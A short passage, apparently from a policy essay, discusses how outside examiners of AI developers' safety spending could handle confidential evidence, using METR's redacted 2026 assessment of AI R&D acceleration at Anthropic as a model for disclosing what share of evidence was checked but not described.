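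Examiners would need access to confidential projects, and the developer would want to control what they published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how this works. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had a high level of access to the company and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so assessing it still required judgement.

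METR had secured the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Examiners of safety spending could do the same by reporting what share of the sole-purpose column they had checked but couldn't describe. Readers would then know how much of the column they had to take on the examiners' word.
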